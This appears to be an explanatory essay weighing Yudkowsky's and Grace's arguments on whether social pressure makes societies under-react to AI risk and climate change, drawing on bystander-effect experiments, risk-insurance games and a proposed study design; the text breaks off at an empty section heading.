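# Do societies respond less to AI risk and climate change than isolated individuals would?

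## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

People have to judge the risks of climate change and advanced artificial intelligence years before the worst harm could arrive, and they mostly do so around other people. Two writers on AI risk have made opposite claims about how that affects their response. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, argued in 2017 that people hold back on AI because they fear looking foolish in front of one another. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop, guessed in 2021 that society does much more about AI risk and climate change than the average person would do if they had no contact with anyone else on the subject.

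Both claims compare society's response with how individuals would respond alone. This is different from asking whether society does enough given the size of the danger, because a society could do more than its members would alone and still do far too little.

The two dangers also differ in how certain they are. Climate change is slow, because greenhouse gases build up over decades, and much of the damage falls on people who did not emit them, but the basic physics is not in serious doubt. The fear about AI is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do roughly any intellectual work a person can, would escape human control and kill or disempower everyone. Informed people disagree about whether that could happen at all. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) reviewed a recent book-length statement of the fear and considered the main questions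 still open. In a survey of machine learning researchers that Grace (2021) helped to run, the median respondent gave about a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, listed as a new post in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires, and students who were alone reported it far more readily than students in groups of three.

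His explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. Each student feels uneasy about the smoke but does not want to look panicky over something that may be nothing, so each acts calm while checking how the others react. Since the others are also acting calm, each student takes their calm as evidence that the smoke is harmless.

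Yudkowsky adds a claim about self-knowledge that most of the essay depends on. He thinks the students attribute their hesitation to uncertainty about whether there is a fire, when they are really unsure how the others will judge them.

Yudkowsky argues for this using the example of a fire alarm. An alarm is rather poor evidence of fire. He could not recall ever having left a building for one and found a real fire, and he considers smoke coming from under a door stronger evidence. Yet people who hesitate when they see smoke will leave when the alarm rings. If they hesitated because they doubted there was a fire, they should be even less willing to leave for an alarm. He concludes that the alarm gets people to leave by creating common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each person knows that all the others have heard the alarm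 too, so anyone can walk out without losing face.

He then turns to AI. In 2017 many researchers thought AGI was too far off for useful safety work. Yudkowsky replies that people who say "later" are waiting for an event that will make it clear to everybody that it is time to start, and that no such event is coming. He cites experts who failed to foresee their own breakthroughs. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. If leading researchers cannot see a breakthrough coming, Yudkowsky argues, other people will have even less to go on, and each new sign will stay open to dispute. He also concludes that the conditions prominent researchers had said would convince them AGI was near, such as seeing for themselves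 how to build it, would be met only when it was too late.

Another part of the case is about social pressure among experts. At a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very distant, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. He took this to mean that the panelists had been saying what they thought a sober scientist should say, without having made a forecast. He interpreted a 2017 survey by Grace and colleagues in the same way. Respondents asked when machines could do every *occupation* gave a median date 121 years away, while those asked about every *task* gave one 44 years away. The questions are nearly identical, but the gap between the answers is weak evidence of social pressure. As a commenter on the essay pointed out,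 the first group had already given dates for several particular occupations, and may have chosen a later final date to stay consistent.

Yudkowsky offers readers a test. Suppose you think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and this feels too uncertain to act on. Now imagine that everyone on Earth gives the same 50% and agrees on the right thing to do at 50%. If acting suddenly feels easy, then by his reasoning you were uncertain about other people, not about AGI.

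The test compares the present world with one in which everyone agrees, whereas the lone student in the smoke-filled room has nobody to agree with. Yudkowsky never says outright that isolated people would do more about AI than society does. His analogy to the smoke-filled room implies it, so the claim is only as strong as that analogy.

The essay ends with a choice between acting now, despite the discomfort, and waiting until it is too late to help much. Yudkowsky has since kept to his psychological explanation. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, quotes him on humanity's "long history of not wanting to sound alarmist". He now sounds a little less absolute about outside events. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes "warning shots", a term used in AI governance, as events, often harmful but short of extinction, that could persuade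 the many people still waiting for more evidence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "Maybe" in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add that such an event would be useful only to people who had prepared for it.

### Grace's reply

Grace says she strongly agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay. She breaks his account into five steps: (1) people dislike looking scared; (2) so they respond less cautiously to ambiguous danger when others can see them; (3) they also look to each other for evidence about the danger; (4) so each person's underreaction feeds everyone else's; and (5) a fire alarm overcomes this by making precaution socially acceptable. She calls the first four steps *fear shame*, the hypothesis that fear of looking afraid suppresses caution in public. She accepts this hypothesis for the sake of argument,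 with some doubts that she returns to later, but disputes the fifth step.

Grace points out that fire alarms often fail to get anybody to leave. She describes a filmed test in which people heard an alarm and waited for someone to tell them what to do, some of them growing more nervous as they waited. In a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, ten people died, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals although they could see the smoke and hear the alarms. Grace is not sure how well the social explanation of those deaths holds up. She also collects a month's worth of tweets from people cheerfully ignoring alarms. The tweets are her weakest evidence, since some of the alarms may have been drills or known nuisances, as one reader objected.

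Grace thinks that when alarms work, they work in several ways at once. They wake people who are asleep, make a noise that nobody wants to sit through, and, in a school or dormitory, mean that someone in authority will make trouble for anyone who stays. They also give nervous people something to point to besides their own nerves. She applies this last point to AI. In 2021 it was easier to say "have you seen GPT-3 though?", about OpenAI's language model of the time, than to admit to finding AI scary. Each of these mechanisms can work a little or a lot, and none requires the whole world to see the danger at the same moment. If she is right, Yudkowsky's inference from the alarm to a hidden fear of embarrassment is much weaker, because people have many other reasons to leave when an alarm sounds.

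Grace describes a gradual process instead of an alarm. Somebody asks lightly whether anyone else can smell something. A second person sniffs, says yes, and asks if it is smoke. A third frowns and goes to look. People show a little concern, see how others react, and then show more or less the next time. Embarrassment slows this down, and people often make the first remark as a joke so that they can take it back. But Grace thinks that when people can observe each other, concern and action still build up, more slowly but "way more than none".

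Grace's examples come from her own life and point in different directions. Once, at three in the morning, her boyfriend came to her door to ask if she could smell smoke, and she could reassure him because she had already checked the house. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that company mainly paralyses people. Another time, she was in a foreign city with colleagues when they heard a very loud bang. They glanced around, joked about it and changed the subject, while she kept worrying and quietly looked for news on her phone. Grace grants that the second story is a good case of fear shame, but she thinks the group's concern could have escalated and just happened to subside. She may be right, but a process that can either raise or lower concern will not reliably bring a group to the right level, and she does not claim that it will.

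The people who leave first matter most in her account. Someone who gets up and leaves has staked their reputation on there being a fire. Those still seated now have a reason to think a fire more likely, and they know the others are thinking the same, so the second person to leave risks less socially than the first, and the third less still. In a large enough crowd, those who leave become a group with its own loyalties and some disdain for the people still inside. Grace thinks climate change reached this stage long ago. In some political communities, people are now embarrassed *not* to voice concern about it. She adds that people took considerable precautions on ambiguous evidence about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA, though she knows of nothing that worked like a fire alarm in those cases.

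### The guess about AI risk and climate change

Grace's sentence on AI risk and climate change comes late in the essay, under the heading "Is there a bias at all?". By then she has moved from fire alarms to fear shame itself, and is asking whether the smoke experiment shows that groups misjudge danger. She notes that a difference between groups and individuals doesn't show which is mistaken. Three people who each find the evidence doubtful may have better grounds for sitting still than one person does. And since experimenters never put anyone in real danger, it is hard to know how groups and individuals would compare if they did. She then guesses that society does "much more" about AI risk and climate change than the average of what individuals would do if they had somehow been isolated from others on the topic.

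She offers no data for it. Her next remarks are about whether groups lean toward calm in general. She notes that people often warn against starting a panic, which suggests that panics happen, and that in a poll of her Twitter followers a decent minority felt pressure toward caution more often than against it. Neither observation is evidence about the size of the response to AI or climate change. The word "somehow" also hides a difficulty, because nearly everything a person knows about either subject came from other people.

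Grace makes this guess even though she thinks the social pressures against fear are probably somewhat stronger than the pressures for it, and that many particular situations show a clear bias against caution. She doubts that fear is the main issue. Walking out of a smoky room feels to her much like wearing a cape in public, or like getting up in front of a roomful of people because hundred-dollar bills seem to be falling past the window. In each case a person does something conspicuous that nobody else is doing. If that is the real obstacle, it can discourage either caution or incaution, depending on what everyone else is doing. A friend of hers found going without a mask among masked people about as hard as wearing an oversized one.

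Yudkowsky and Grace both think that people hide alarm and read each other's faces for information, and that the result on the whole is less caution than the evidence calls for. They disagree about how strong the effect is. Yudkowsky thinks it comes close to paralysis, and that people should act now because the uncertainty will not clear. Grace thinks it slows a response that happens anyway, so people should correct for the bias, voice mildly embarrassing worries so that the next speaker finds it easier, and help write cautious policies ahead of time, when nobody has to look frightened. She does not think the absence of an alarm is in itself a reason to act.

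In a footnote, she says she is more worried about AI than average and suspects that people will act together too late. This is compatible with her guess, which is only about whether isolated people would do less.

One of the sharper replies to Grace's essay confuses whether societies act in time with whether they do more than isolated individuals would. The commenter accepted that most dangers come without a fire alarm, but saw this as bad news because it leaves people no way to create common knowledge in time. The commenter found remarkably little evidence that people coordinate well *before* a disaster, and listed Covid-19, the *Challenger* disaster, Chernobyl and continuing global warming as refutations of Grace's whole thesis. These cases do count against her hope that small exchanges of worry add up to action soon enough to matter. But a world that failed to stop global warming may still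 have done more about it than its inhabitants would have done separately, so the cases don't refute the guess that societies respond more than isolated individuals would. Another reader, who summarised the essay for people working on AI safety, was milder. This reader thought Yudkowsky's picture was too all-or-nothing but that Grace had not disproved the bias toward incaution, and said that much of their own work already consisted of the small steps she recommends.

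## What would count as responding more than an isolated individual?

Grace's guess about isolated individuals is true for an uninteresting reason if we read it literally. Someone who learned nothing from others about climate change wouldn't know about it, since nobody can detect a rise in the planet's average temperature from their own surroundings. The same goes for AI risk. People who don't know about a danger spend nothing on addressing it, so a society that spends anything does more than they do.

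In a fair comparison, an *isolated individual* is someone who knows the facts about a risk but not how other people react to it. The *isolation baseline* is how isolated individuals would behave on average.

Facts and reactions are harder to separate for AI than for climate change. A climate briefing can describe temperature records and the physics of greenhouse gases without mentioning how worried anybody is. With AI, much of what a layperson can learn from is expert opinion. For instance, the median machine learning researcher's estimate of a 5% chance of disaster is both evidence about the danger and a report of how other people have reacted to it. Readers who see this estimate are no longer quite isolated, but without it they would lack some of the best evidence available to them. Anyone making the comparison should probably try it both with and without such estimates.

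### Four baselines

Almost nobody is isolated in this sense, so most of the evidence compares society with people who have been hearing about the danger from each other for years. Different ways of making that comparison can give very different answers.

The *voluntary-action baseline* is what people in ordinary society pay or do about a risk without being required to, such as donating money or giving up flying. The *policy-demand baseline* is what people say or vote that the law should require of everyone. The *personal-safety baseline* is what people would pay to avoid a given chance of death, inferred from their ordinary spending on their own safety. When people buy a safer car, for example, they pay for a small cut in their risk of dying. Economists scale such payments up to one expected death avoided and call the result the value of a statistical life.

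An invented town shows how much these can differ. Its residents live below an old dam and would each voluntarily give 5 a year towards repairs, but they would vote for a compulsory levy of 60 a head. The dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing any given resident each year, and the residents' other safety spending works out at 3 million per expected death avoided, which implies that each would pay 300 a year to remove the danger. The council levies 40 a head, which is more than residents would give voluntarily but less than they would vote for and less than their other safety spending implies.

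The council raises eight times what the residents would give unasked, two thirds of what they would vote for, and about 13% of what their safety spending implies. So the town does far more about the dam than its people would do by themselves, but far less than they want.

None of these figures measures what an isolated resident would give. The residents who would give 5 have spent years watching their neighbours ignore the dam, or perhaps listening to them complain about it. If a resident who read the engineer's report in isolation would give 80, then neighbours have reduced what people are willing to give, and Yudkowsky's picture fits the town. If that resident would give 1, and gives 5 only because a neighbour asked for a donation, Grace's picture fits better.

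Yudkowsky and Grace could also both be right. Suppose the lone reader would give 20, the neighbours' calm reduces this to 5, and the council levies 40 anyway. Other people's presence has then suppressed individual concern, as Yudkowsky says, but the town still does twice as much as its residents would in isolation, as Grace guesses. Councils can prevent free riding (letting others pay for a benefit one will enjoy anyway) by taxing, and people in a smoky room have no equivalent power. So experiments on embarrassment cannot by themselves show whether Grace's guess is right, even if they come out exactly as Yudkowsky expects.

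### Concern, averages and adequacy

People who argue about whether society under-responds often compare what individuals say with what governments do, which makes individuals look better than they are. *Revealed Preferences for Climate Protection when the Purely Individual Perspective is Relaxed* (Löschel, Sturm and Uehleke, 2013) summarises research on what people will pay for climate protection, and reports that studies using real payments find much lower sums than studies using hypothetical questions. Grace's guess is about the behaviour of both individuals and societies, so a poll in which most people call themselves very worried is not evidence against it unless the worry comes with some willingness to pay or to accept rules.

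The answer also depends on whether we compare society with the mean individual or the median one. In an experiment with real money by Löschel and colleagues, participants were willing to pay a mean of 11 euros per tonne of carbon dioxide but a median of only 5. A society that paid 8 euros a tonne would be doing less than the mean participant and more than the median one. Similarly, in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) offered people insurance against very unlikely losses with large sums at stake. Many would pay nothing, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Grace wrote "average", so a few generous people can greatly raise the baseline for her comparison. In the town, the average gift would be 5 if one resident in ten gave 50 and the rest gave nothing, but the median gift would be zero.

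The experiment by Schade and colleagues also casts doubt on the personal-safety baseline, which assumes that people pay roughly in proportion to the chance of harm. When the experimenters described the chance of loss only vaguely, making it a thousand times larger hardly changed the amount people would pay. People's worry predicted that amount much better than their estimate of how likely the loss was. The town's figure of 300 is therefore less precise than it looks, as any similar figure for AI or the climate will be.

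Whether society does enough is a separate question. If repairing the dam takes 25 a head, the council's 40 is more than enough, even though the residents would vote for more. If it takes 400, the council and the residents all fall short, whichever measure above is used. Isolated individuals may also be a poor guide to the right amount. Grace considers the possibility that people on their own tend to panic and check things that don't need checking, and that company sensibly calms them down.

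### What each side should expect to find

For each baseline, the table gives one observation that would favour Grace and one that would favour Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky made no prediction about public budgets, so his column lists what we would expect to see if the smoke-filled room experiment were a good model of society.

| Baseline | Would favour Grace | Would favour Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | People who learn the facts alone do less, on average, than society does per head | People who learn the facts alone do more than society does per head, and do less once others can see them |
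| Voluntary action | Governments and companies spend more per head than people give unasked | People give more than institutions spend, and give more in private than in public |
| Policy demand | Policy goes as far as most people would vote for, or further | Policy stops well short of what most people would vote for, and people underestimate how many others agree with them |
| Personal safety | Public spending per expected death avoided matches what people spend on themselves | Public spending per expected death avoided is far lower |

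Some of these tests are easier to pass than others. Governments outspend voluntary donors on roads and sewers too, so they would be expected to beat the voluntary-action baseline, and doing so is fairly weak evidence in Grace's favour.

Yudkowsky's column has the opposite weakness, because things other than embarrassment can keep a society from responding. Industry lobbying could keep policy below what voters want even if everyone spoke their mind. The policy-demand row therefore includes the condition that people misjudge each other's views. Without that misperception, a shortfall in policy is a different kind of political failure.

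A shortfall against the personal-safety baseline is even weaker evidence, because people may mind a danger less when others face it with them. Manghi and Di Cagno (2026), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, asked people what they would pay to remove an unlikely but catastrophic loss. One version described the risk as the participant's own and the other described it as shared by a group, with the same odds and losses in both. People named lower sums when the risk was shared, though answers to hypothetical questions may not match what people would actually pay. In the town, some of the drop from 300 to 60 could happen even if nobody worried about looking foolish.

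### An experiment that would test it directly

Surveys and budgets cannot supply the isolation baseline, but an experiment could get reasonably close. Each participant receives 40 euros in cash and reads the same neutral two-page brief about one danger. They then decide how much of the money to give towards a named remedy, such as cancelling carbon emission permits or funding research on AI safety. To give, they have to get up and put money in a box, because nobody can be embarrassed by a choice that nobody sees. A random draw puts each participant in one of these conditions:

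- alone, with no information about what anyone else does;
- in a silent group of five, who can see each other and the box but may not talk;
- in a discussing group of five, who talk for ten minutes before each decides separately;
- in a voting group of five, who talk and then vote on a sum that all of them must pay.

Comparing the silent groups with the lone readers would test whether being around others makes people less cautious. It would do little to show whether Grace or Yudkowsky is right, because Grace provisionally accepts that people act less on a danger when others are watching. The discussing groups are more informative, since she thinks concern builds when people can trade impressions, while Yudkowsky's account suggests that each person's show of calm will reassure the rest. The voting groups are the most like a government, and Grace's guess about society implies that they would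 respond much more than the lone readers.

If the voting groups did pay more, the cause could be either being together or knowing that the vote binds everyone. A fifth condition would separate the two. Some participants would read the brief alone, then vote with four strangers they never meet on a sum that binds all five. If they support as large a sum as the voting groups do, the increase comes from binding everyone, and being together adds nothing.

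The voting rule can also shift the result without changing anyone's mind. For example, if 60% of people favour giving, and five people picked at random decide by majority vote without influencing each other, the group will give about 68% of the time. *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, an experiment on majority and unanimous voting, separates the effects of discussion from those of the voting procedure. Both affected decisions in tasks with a demonstrably right answer, but only the voting procedure did in tasks that were matters of judgement. The analysis should therefore compare the ballots people cast as well as the sums their groups pay.

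The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose the outcome is whether a person gives, or votes for, at least 10 euros, and that 50% do so in one condition and 60% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each condition needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² = 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 385 people.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle bracket measures how much individual answers vary, and the divisor is the square of the difference the experimenters hope to find.

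A sample of 385 people is enough for the lone readers. Five people who have sat in a room together provide less information than five independent people, because they tend to end up alike. Statisticians measure this likeness with an intra-group correlation, which runs from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). If the correlation is 0.2, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8, so each group condition needs 385 × 1.8 = 693 people, or about 700 in 140 groups. The four basic conditions then take roughly 2,500 people and 100,000 euros in cash. Studying the sums that the voting groups pay costs more, because everyone in a group pays the same amount. The correlation is therefore 1 and the factor is 5, so the experimenters would need 385 groups, or 1,925 people.

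Even at that size, the experiment would miss part of what Grace means. The process she describes takes years and produces movements and laws, while a group of five has ten minutes. The participants would also have heard people talk about climate change for years, and no brief can undo that. Using a danger that few people had heard of would test isolation more cleanly, but the test would no longer be about the climate or AI.

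### Experiments that come close

Löschel and colleagues used real money to test how compulsion affects people's willingness to act on climate change. They paid each participant 40 euros and let them buy permits from the European Union's emissions trading system, which the experimenters then withdrew so that no company could use them. In one condition, people bought for themselves. In another, every member of a group had to buy the median quantity its members requested. People were more likely to buy when the choice bound everyone, and the published version, *Revealed preferences for voluntary climate change mitigation* (2017), reports that they were also willing to pay more. Telling people what others had bought in a similar situation made no difference.

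This supports the idea that a society able to bind its members will do more than they would individually. It is weaker evidence about embarrassment, since a report of strangers' purchases is very different from four people watching to see whether you get up. *The Social Dilemma of Microinsurance* (Janssens and Kramer, 2014) reports a similar result among borrowers in Tanzania who were jointly responsible for each other's loans. Borrowers could skip health insurance and rely on the rest of the group to help with the costs of an illness. The experiment largely supported the theory that group insurance binding on everyone removes that temptation.

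Viscusi, Phillips and Kroll's *Risky Investment Decisions* (2011) is the closest match for the silent group. In it, 144 students decided how much to invest in a lawsuit, both alone and in groups of six that could not talk. Spending more raised the chance of winning, but beyond a certain point it cost more than it brought in. In the groups, students could see each other's choices on a screen as they were made and could revise their own. Seeing these choices changed what they invested even when their payoff depended only on their own decision and they already knew all the odds. When the group's median choice bound everyone, students who had invested little tended to invest more, and those who had invested a lot tended to invest less. If concern about a danger works the same way, the effect of being in a group depends on the group's median level of concern. But the study only suggests this,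 because investing in a lawsuit offers a gain and isn't frightening.

The experimental result that most challenges Yudkowsky's side comes from a game about paying for protection. For *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty* (2009), Gong, Baron and Kunreuther had 202 people, most of them students, play a two-player game in which each player was either one person or a group of three who talked and decided together. A player could pay 45 units to reduce the chance of losing 100. Paying cut that chance from 52% to 20% if the other player didn't pay, and from 40% to zero if the other player did. Groups paid 52% of the time and individuals 22%, according to the follow-up, *Why do groups cooperate more than individuals to reduce risks?* (2013). When the experimenters replaced the possible losses with certain losses of the same average size, the result reversed, with groups paying 32% of the time and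 individuals 78%.

In the follow-up, players faced a computer that paid with a known probability, so they had no reason to be nice to it or to hope it would return a favour. Groups still protected themselves more often than lone players, 38% of the time against 29%. The voting rule cannot explain the gap, because three people who each had a 29% chance of voting to pay, and who voted independently, would reach a majority for paying only about 20% of the time. The comparison rests on only 32 lone players and 50 groups.

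Like Yudkowsky, Gong and colleagues suggest that people keep quiet because of how others might judge them, but in their study this silence made the group more cautious. They asked group members why they would hold back from arguing against protection even when they thought going without it was the better strategy. 69% chose avoiding blame if a loss followed, and 54% chose avoiding guilt.

The difference probably comes from what people knew. The players knew the odds and could easily blame anyone who had argued against paying. In the smoke-filled room, nobody was sure there was any danger, so whoever raised the alarm risked looking bad. If this explanation is right, people should respond to climate change, where the basic facts are not in serious doubt, more as they did in the game, and to AI risk more as they did in the smoke-filled room. But Gong and colleagues expect a weaker effect where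 no choice can eliminate the risk, and they give global warming as an example.

The extra caution was also not worth its cost on average. If the other player didn't pay for protection, an unprotected player had an expected loss of 52, while a protected player paid 45 and still had an expected loss of 20, for a total of 65. Groups responded more than individuals did, and a player who cared only about the average result would have responded less than either.

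A later experiment, *Cautious Defection* (Atanasov and Kunreuther, 2016), found that people who represent a group take fewer risks than individuals but also cooperate less. This complicates the comparison with governments, which act through representatives. When the players in Gong and colleagues' game faced other people, paying for protection was both cautious and cooperative. When they faced the computer, caution was the only motive left, and the gap between groups and individuals was 9 percentage points instead of 30, so caution may explain only part of what the groups did in the original game. In climate policy, the cautious choice and the cooperative one often differ. A government anxious to protect its own citizens may build sea walls and leave other countries to cut emissions.

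## Do people react less to danger when others are present?

The relevance of the smoke-filled room experiment to a danger as disputed as AI depends partly on whether people behave the same way in other emergencies.

### The smoke study

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) gave students questionnaires to fill in, then piped harmless white "smoke" into the room through a vent. Some students were alone, some sat in groups of three in which nobody knew about the smoke beforehand, and some sat with two actors who had been told to ignore it.

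Seventy-five percent of the students who were alone reported the smoke. Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups (38%), even though it became thick enough to make people cough. Ten percent of the students sitting with the actors reported it.

According to the paper, which Grace quotes, the other students said afterwards that they had been unsure what the smoke was, but had all decided it wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Several thought it was smog, let in on purpose to imitate a city. Two students from different groups suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly, and didn't seem to mind. Some guessed that it was part of an experiment and put up with it. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

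That last answer can't be right for most of them, given how much the other people changed the results. Latané and Darley concluded that the students either didn't notice the influence or wouldn't admit to it. This fits Yudkowsky's view that people mistake a fear of embarrassment for doubt about the danger, but it fits Latané and Darley's own explanation equally well. According to Grace, they thought that people with relaxed neighbours fail to see the smoke as a possible danger. Students would stay seated under either explanation, whether they hid their suspicion of a fire or never seriously suspected one.

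Grace also describes a filmed rerun of part of the experiment. A lone participant jumps up to investigate, while people surrounded by actors stay where they are, even with a fire alarm ringing. One woman who stayed said she was looking for the slightest reaction from someone else and "kind of needed prodding". Grace adds that not all of the people who stayed looked relaxed. This fits Yudkowsky's version a little better, but a film of a few people is weak evidence.

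### One person's chance and the group's chance

Latané and Darley found that someone reported the smoke in 38% of the groups of three, while 75% of lone students reported it. If each group member had independently had the same 75% chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them would was 0.25³, or 1.6%, so someone should have reported the smoke in 98% of the groups.

We can also work backwards. If the three people acted independently and each had a chance p of reporting, then

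1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.38, which gives p ≈ 0.14.

People in a room affect each other, so the 14% is only a convenient way to express the group result per person. It is still close to the 10% for students who sat with actors, so ordinary strangers seem to have calmed people nearly as much as actors told to look calm.

Chance alone can't plausibly explain the difference, even with only eight groups. If the true rate for groups were 98%, three or fewer of the eight would report the smoke about once in 20 million tries. It is less certain that a group of three is worse at raising the alarm than a single person. If groups and lone students both had a true rate of 75%, three or fewer of the eight groups would still report the smoke about 3% of the time.

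A person can be less likely to act in a group without the group being less likely to act. Suppose that being in a group of three cut each student's chance of reporting danger from 75% to 37%. The chance that at least one of them reported it would be 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%, the same as for a lone student. Latané warned in 1981 that comparing individual and group responses directly is "meaningless", because a larger group has more potential helpers. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues quote his warning in *Would I Be Helped?* (2019) and, citing a 2008 paper by Stalder, say that public and scientific discussion usually ignores the distinction.

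Which of the two chances matters depends on the danger. One report of smoke protects everybody in the building, so only one person needs to make it. Emissions cuts and donations add up across people, so the amount the average person does matters more. In the example above, halving each person's willingness wouldn't affect how often the smoke gets reported, but it would halve the donations. Grace's guess compares society with the *average* individual. The chance that anybody acts is more relevant to whether a society gets a warning at all.

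### Is the smoke study typical?

In the same year, the two psychologists published *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), in which participants who couldn't see each other overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Some believed only they could hear it, and others believed one or four other people could hear it too. Those who thought others were listening felt less personally responsible and were slower to report the seizure. Measures of personality and background generally didn't predict who would help.

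Participants in this study could not look to one another for reassurance or be seen looking frightened. Darley and Latané attributed the result to a *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each person feels less obliged to act because somebody else might. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter in an open textbook, lists this alongside *social inhibition*, the hesitation that comes from being around uncertain or passive people. Grace dislikes needing two theories to explain such similar results. But two causes are plausible because a person listening to the seizure could hope that someone else had already gone for help, while the students in the smoke could see that nobody had.

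The distinction matters for Yudkowsky's argument. Saying openly that you are worried helps when people do nothing because they misread each other's calm, but people who expect someone else to deal with the danger may admit to being worried and still not act. That is close to free riding, although people in Darley and Latané's experiment may have honestly believed that help was on its way.

Researchers have since run many experiments on the *bystander effect*, the finding that people are less likely to help when others are present. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined the results of experiments on dangerous and non-dangerous emergencies. Philpot and colleagues describe the overall effect as small to medium, which they equate with an odds ratio of about 1.75. With an effect of that size, someone who had a 75% chance of helping when alone (odds of 3 to 1) would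 have about a 63% chance when others were present (odds of 3 to 1.75).

An effect of that size would hardly have shown up in the smoke-filled room experiment. It would have lowered each person's chance of reporting the smoke from 75% to 63%, and somebody would still have reported it in 95% of groups of three. The actual fall was from 75% to the equivalent of 14% per person, an odds ratio of about 18. Yudkowsky's example therefore shows a much larger effect than usual, and anyone who takes it as typical will expect people in groups to be far more passive than they are.

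The size of the effect also depends on how great the danger is. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported an earlier experiment by Fischer and other colleagues in which a man became violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with someone else. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%.

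A second person would make it less likely that anyone helped against the small man, but more likely that someone helped against the large man. If two ordinary participants each behaved like those with company and decided independently, at least one would go to help against the small man about 12% of the time, compared with 50% for a person alone. Against the large man, at least one would go about 64% of the time, compared with 44% for a person alone.

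One likely reason is that an attack by a big man is harder to explain away. If so, the bystander effect should be strongest where people can tell themselves nothing is wrong, as they could with the smoke. But a second person is also more useful against a big attacker, which could encourage people to step in even if they judged both attacks equally real. The experiment varied how dangerous the situation was, and may or may not have also varied how ambiguous it was.

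### What people do in real conflicts

Experimenters can't expose people to real violence, so Philpot and colleagues used surveillance footage from Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. They started with 1,225 clips and kept 219 that showed a conflict in enough detail to follow. On average, the conflicts had about 16 bystanders and lasted a little over three minutes.

At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and on average nearly four did. The intervention rate did not differ significantly between the three countries, although people feel much less safe in Cape Town. Each additional bystander was associated with about 10% higher odds that someone would help the victim.

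The researchers defined help broadly, including calming gestures and touches, pulling an attacker away and comforting a victim. Some of the conflicts were only animated disagreements. Earlier estimates were lower and varied widely. In two studies of police case files, bystanders intervened in 11% and 74% of incidents, and observers of bar fights saw somebody try to calm things down in 26% to 40%. Philpot and colleagues argue that case files and observers miss much of what happens in a chaotic fight. This is plausible, but police might also not have bothered to record some gestures that the researchers counted as help.

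People sometimes treat such footage as a refutation of the bystander effect. It isn't one, as a calculation with the smoke study's numbers shows. If each of 16 bystanders had only a 14% chance of acting, the equivalent figure for students in the smoke-filled room, then somebody would act in

1 − 0.86¹⁶ ≈ 0.91, or 91% of cases.

The cameras recorded almost exactly this. If each bystander had been as hesitant as those students, someone would still nearly always have helped, because the crowds were so large. The bystanders were less hesitant than the students, since the average number who helped was about 23% of the average number present. But the footage can't show whether the same people would have done more alone, because Philpot and colleagues had no comparison group of lone bystanders.

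There is weak evidence that bystanders become less willing to intervene in a fight as the crowd grows. If every bystander had a 14% chance of helping regardless of crowd size, each extra person would raise the odds that somebody helps by at least 16%. The estimated increase is lower, at 10%. But the margin of error runs from 3% to 18%, which includes 16%, and fights that attract large crowds may differ from other fights.

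The same researchers studied 80 filmed conflicts for *Does Danger Level Affect Bystander Intervention in Real-Life Conflicts?* Bystanders were 19 times more likely to intervene when there was danger than when there was none. Whether the danger was low, medium or high made no detectable difference. With only 80 conflicts, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of severity. Still, we would expect this pattern if people mainly need to recognise that a situation is dangerous, and don't adjust their response much to how dangerous it is.

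### Were the groups wrong?

The smoke was harmless, so the students who ignored it were right, and Grace thinks they deserve some benefit of the doubt. Perhaps the lone students overreacted.

Grace says that Latané and Darley considered and rejected a similar idea, that company simply makes people braver. If it did, students in groups should have recognised a possible fire and been better able to tolerate it. Instead they decided that there was no fire. Grace isn't convinced, because someone inclined to be fearless might interpret the smoke differently. The interviews can't settle this, since the students were bad at identifying their own motives.

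A better reason to think that the groups were wrong is that reporting the smoke took little effort. The lone students just left the room and told someone, which is sensible even if the chance of a fire is only a few per cent. The groups turned out to be right because the experimenters had chosen harmless smoke, and nothing suggests that the groups could tell it from the dangerous kind. Some students guessed that they were in an experiment, but the lone students could have guessed that too.

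Groups could still judge better than individuals when their members have different information and share it. Three people who each sniff the air and say what they think know more than one person does, but they may lose that advantage if they silently copy each other's calm. In the condition with the actors, 90% of the students went along with the actors' calm, even though it contained no information about the smoke.

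### From a smoky room to a slow danger

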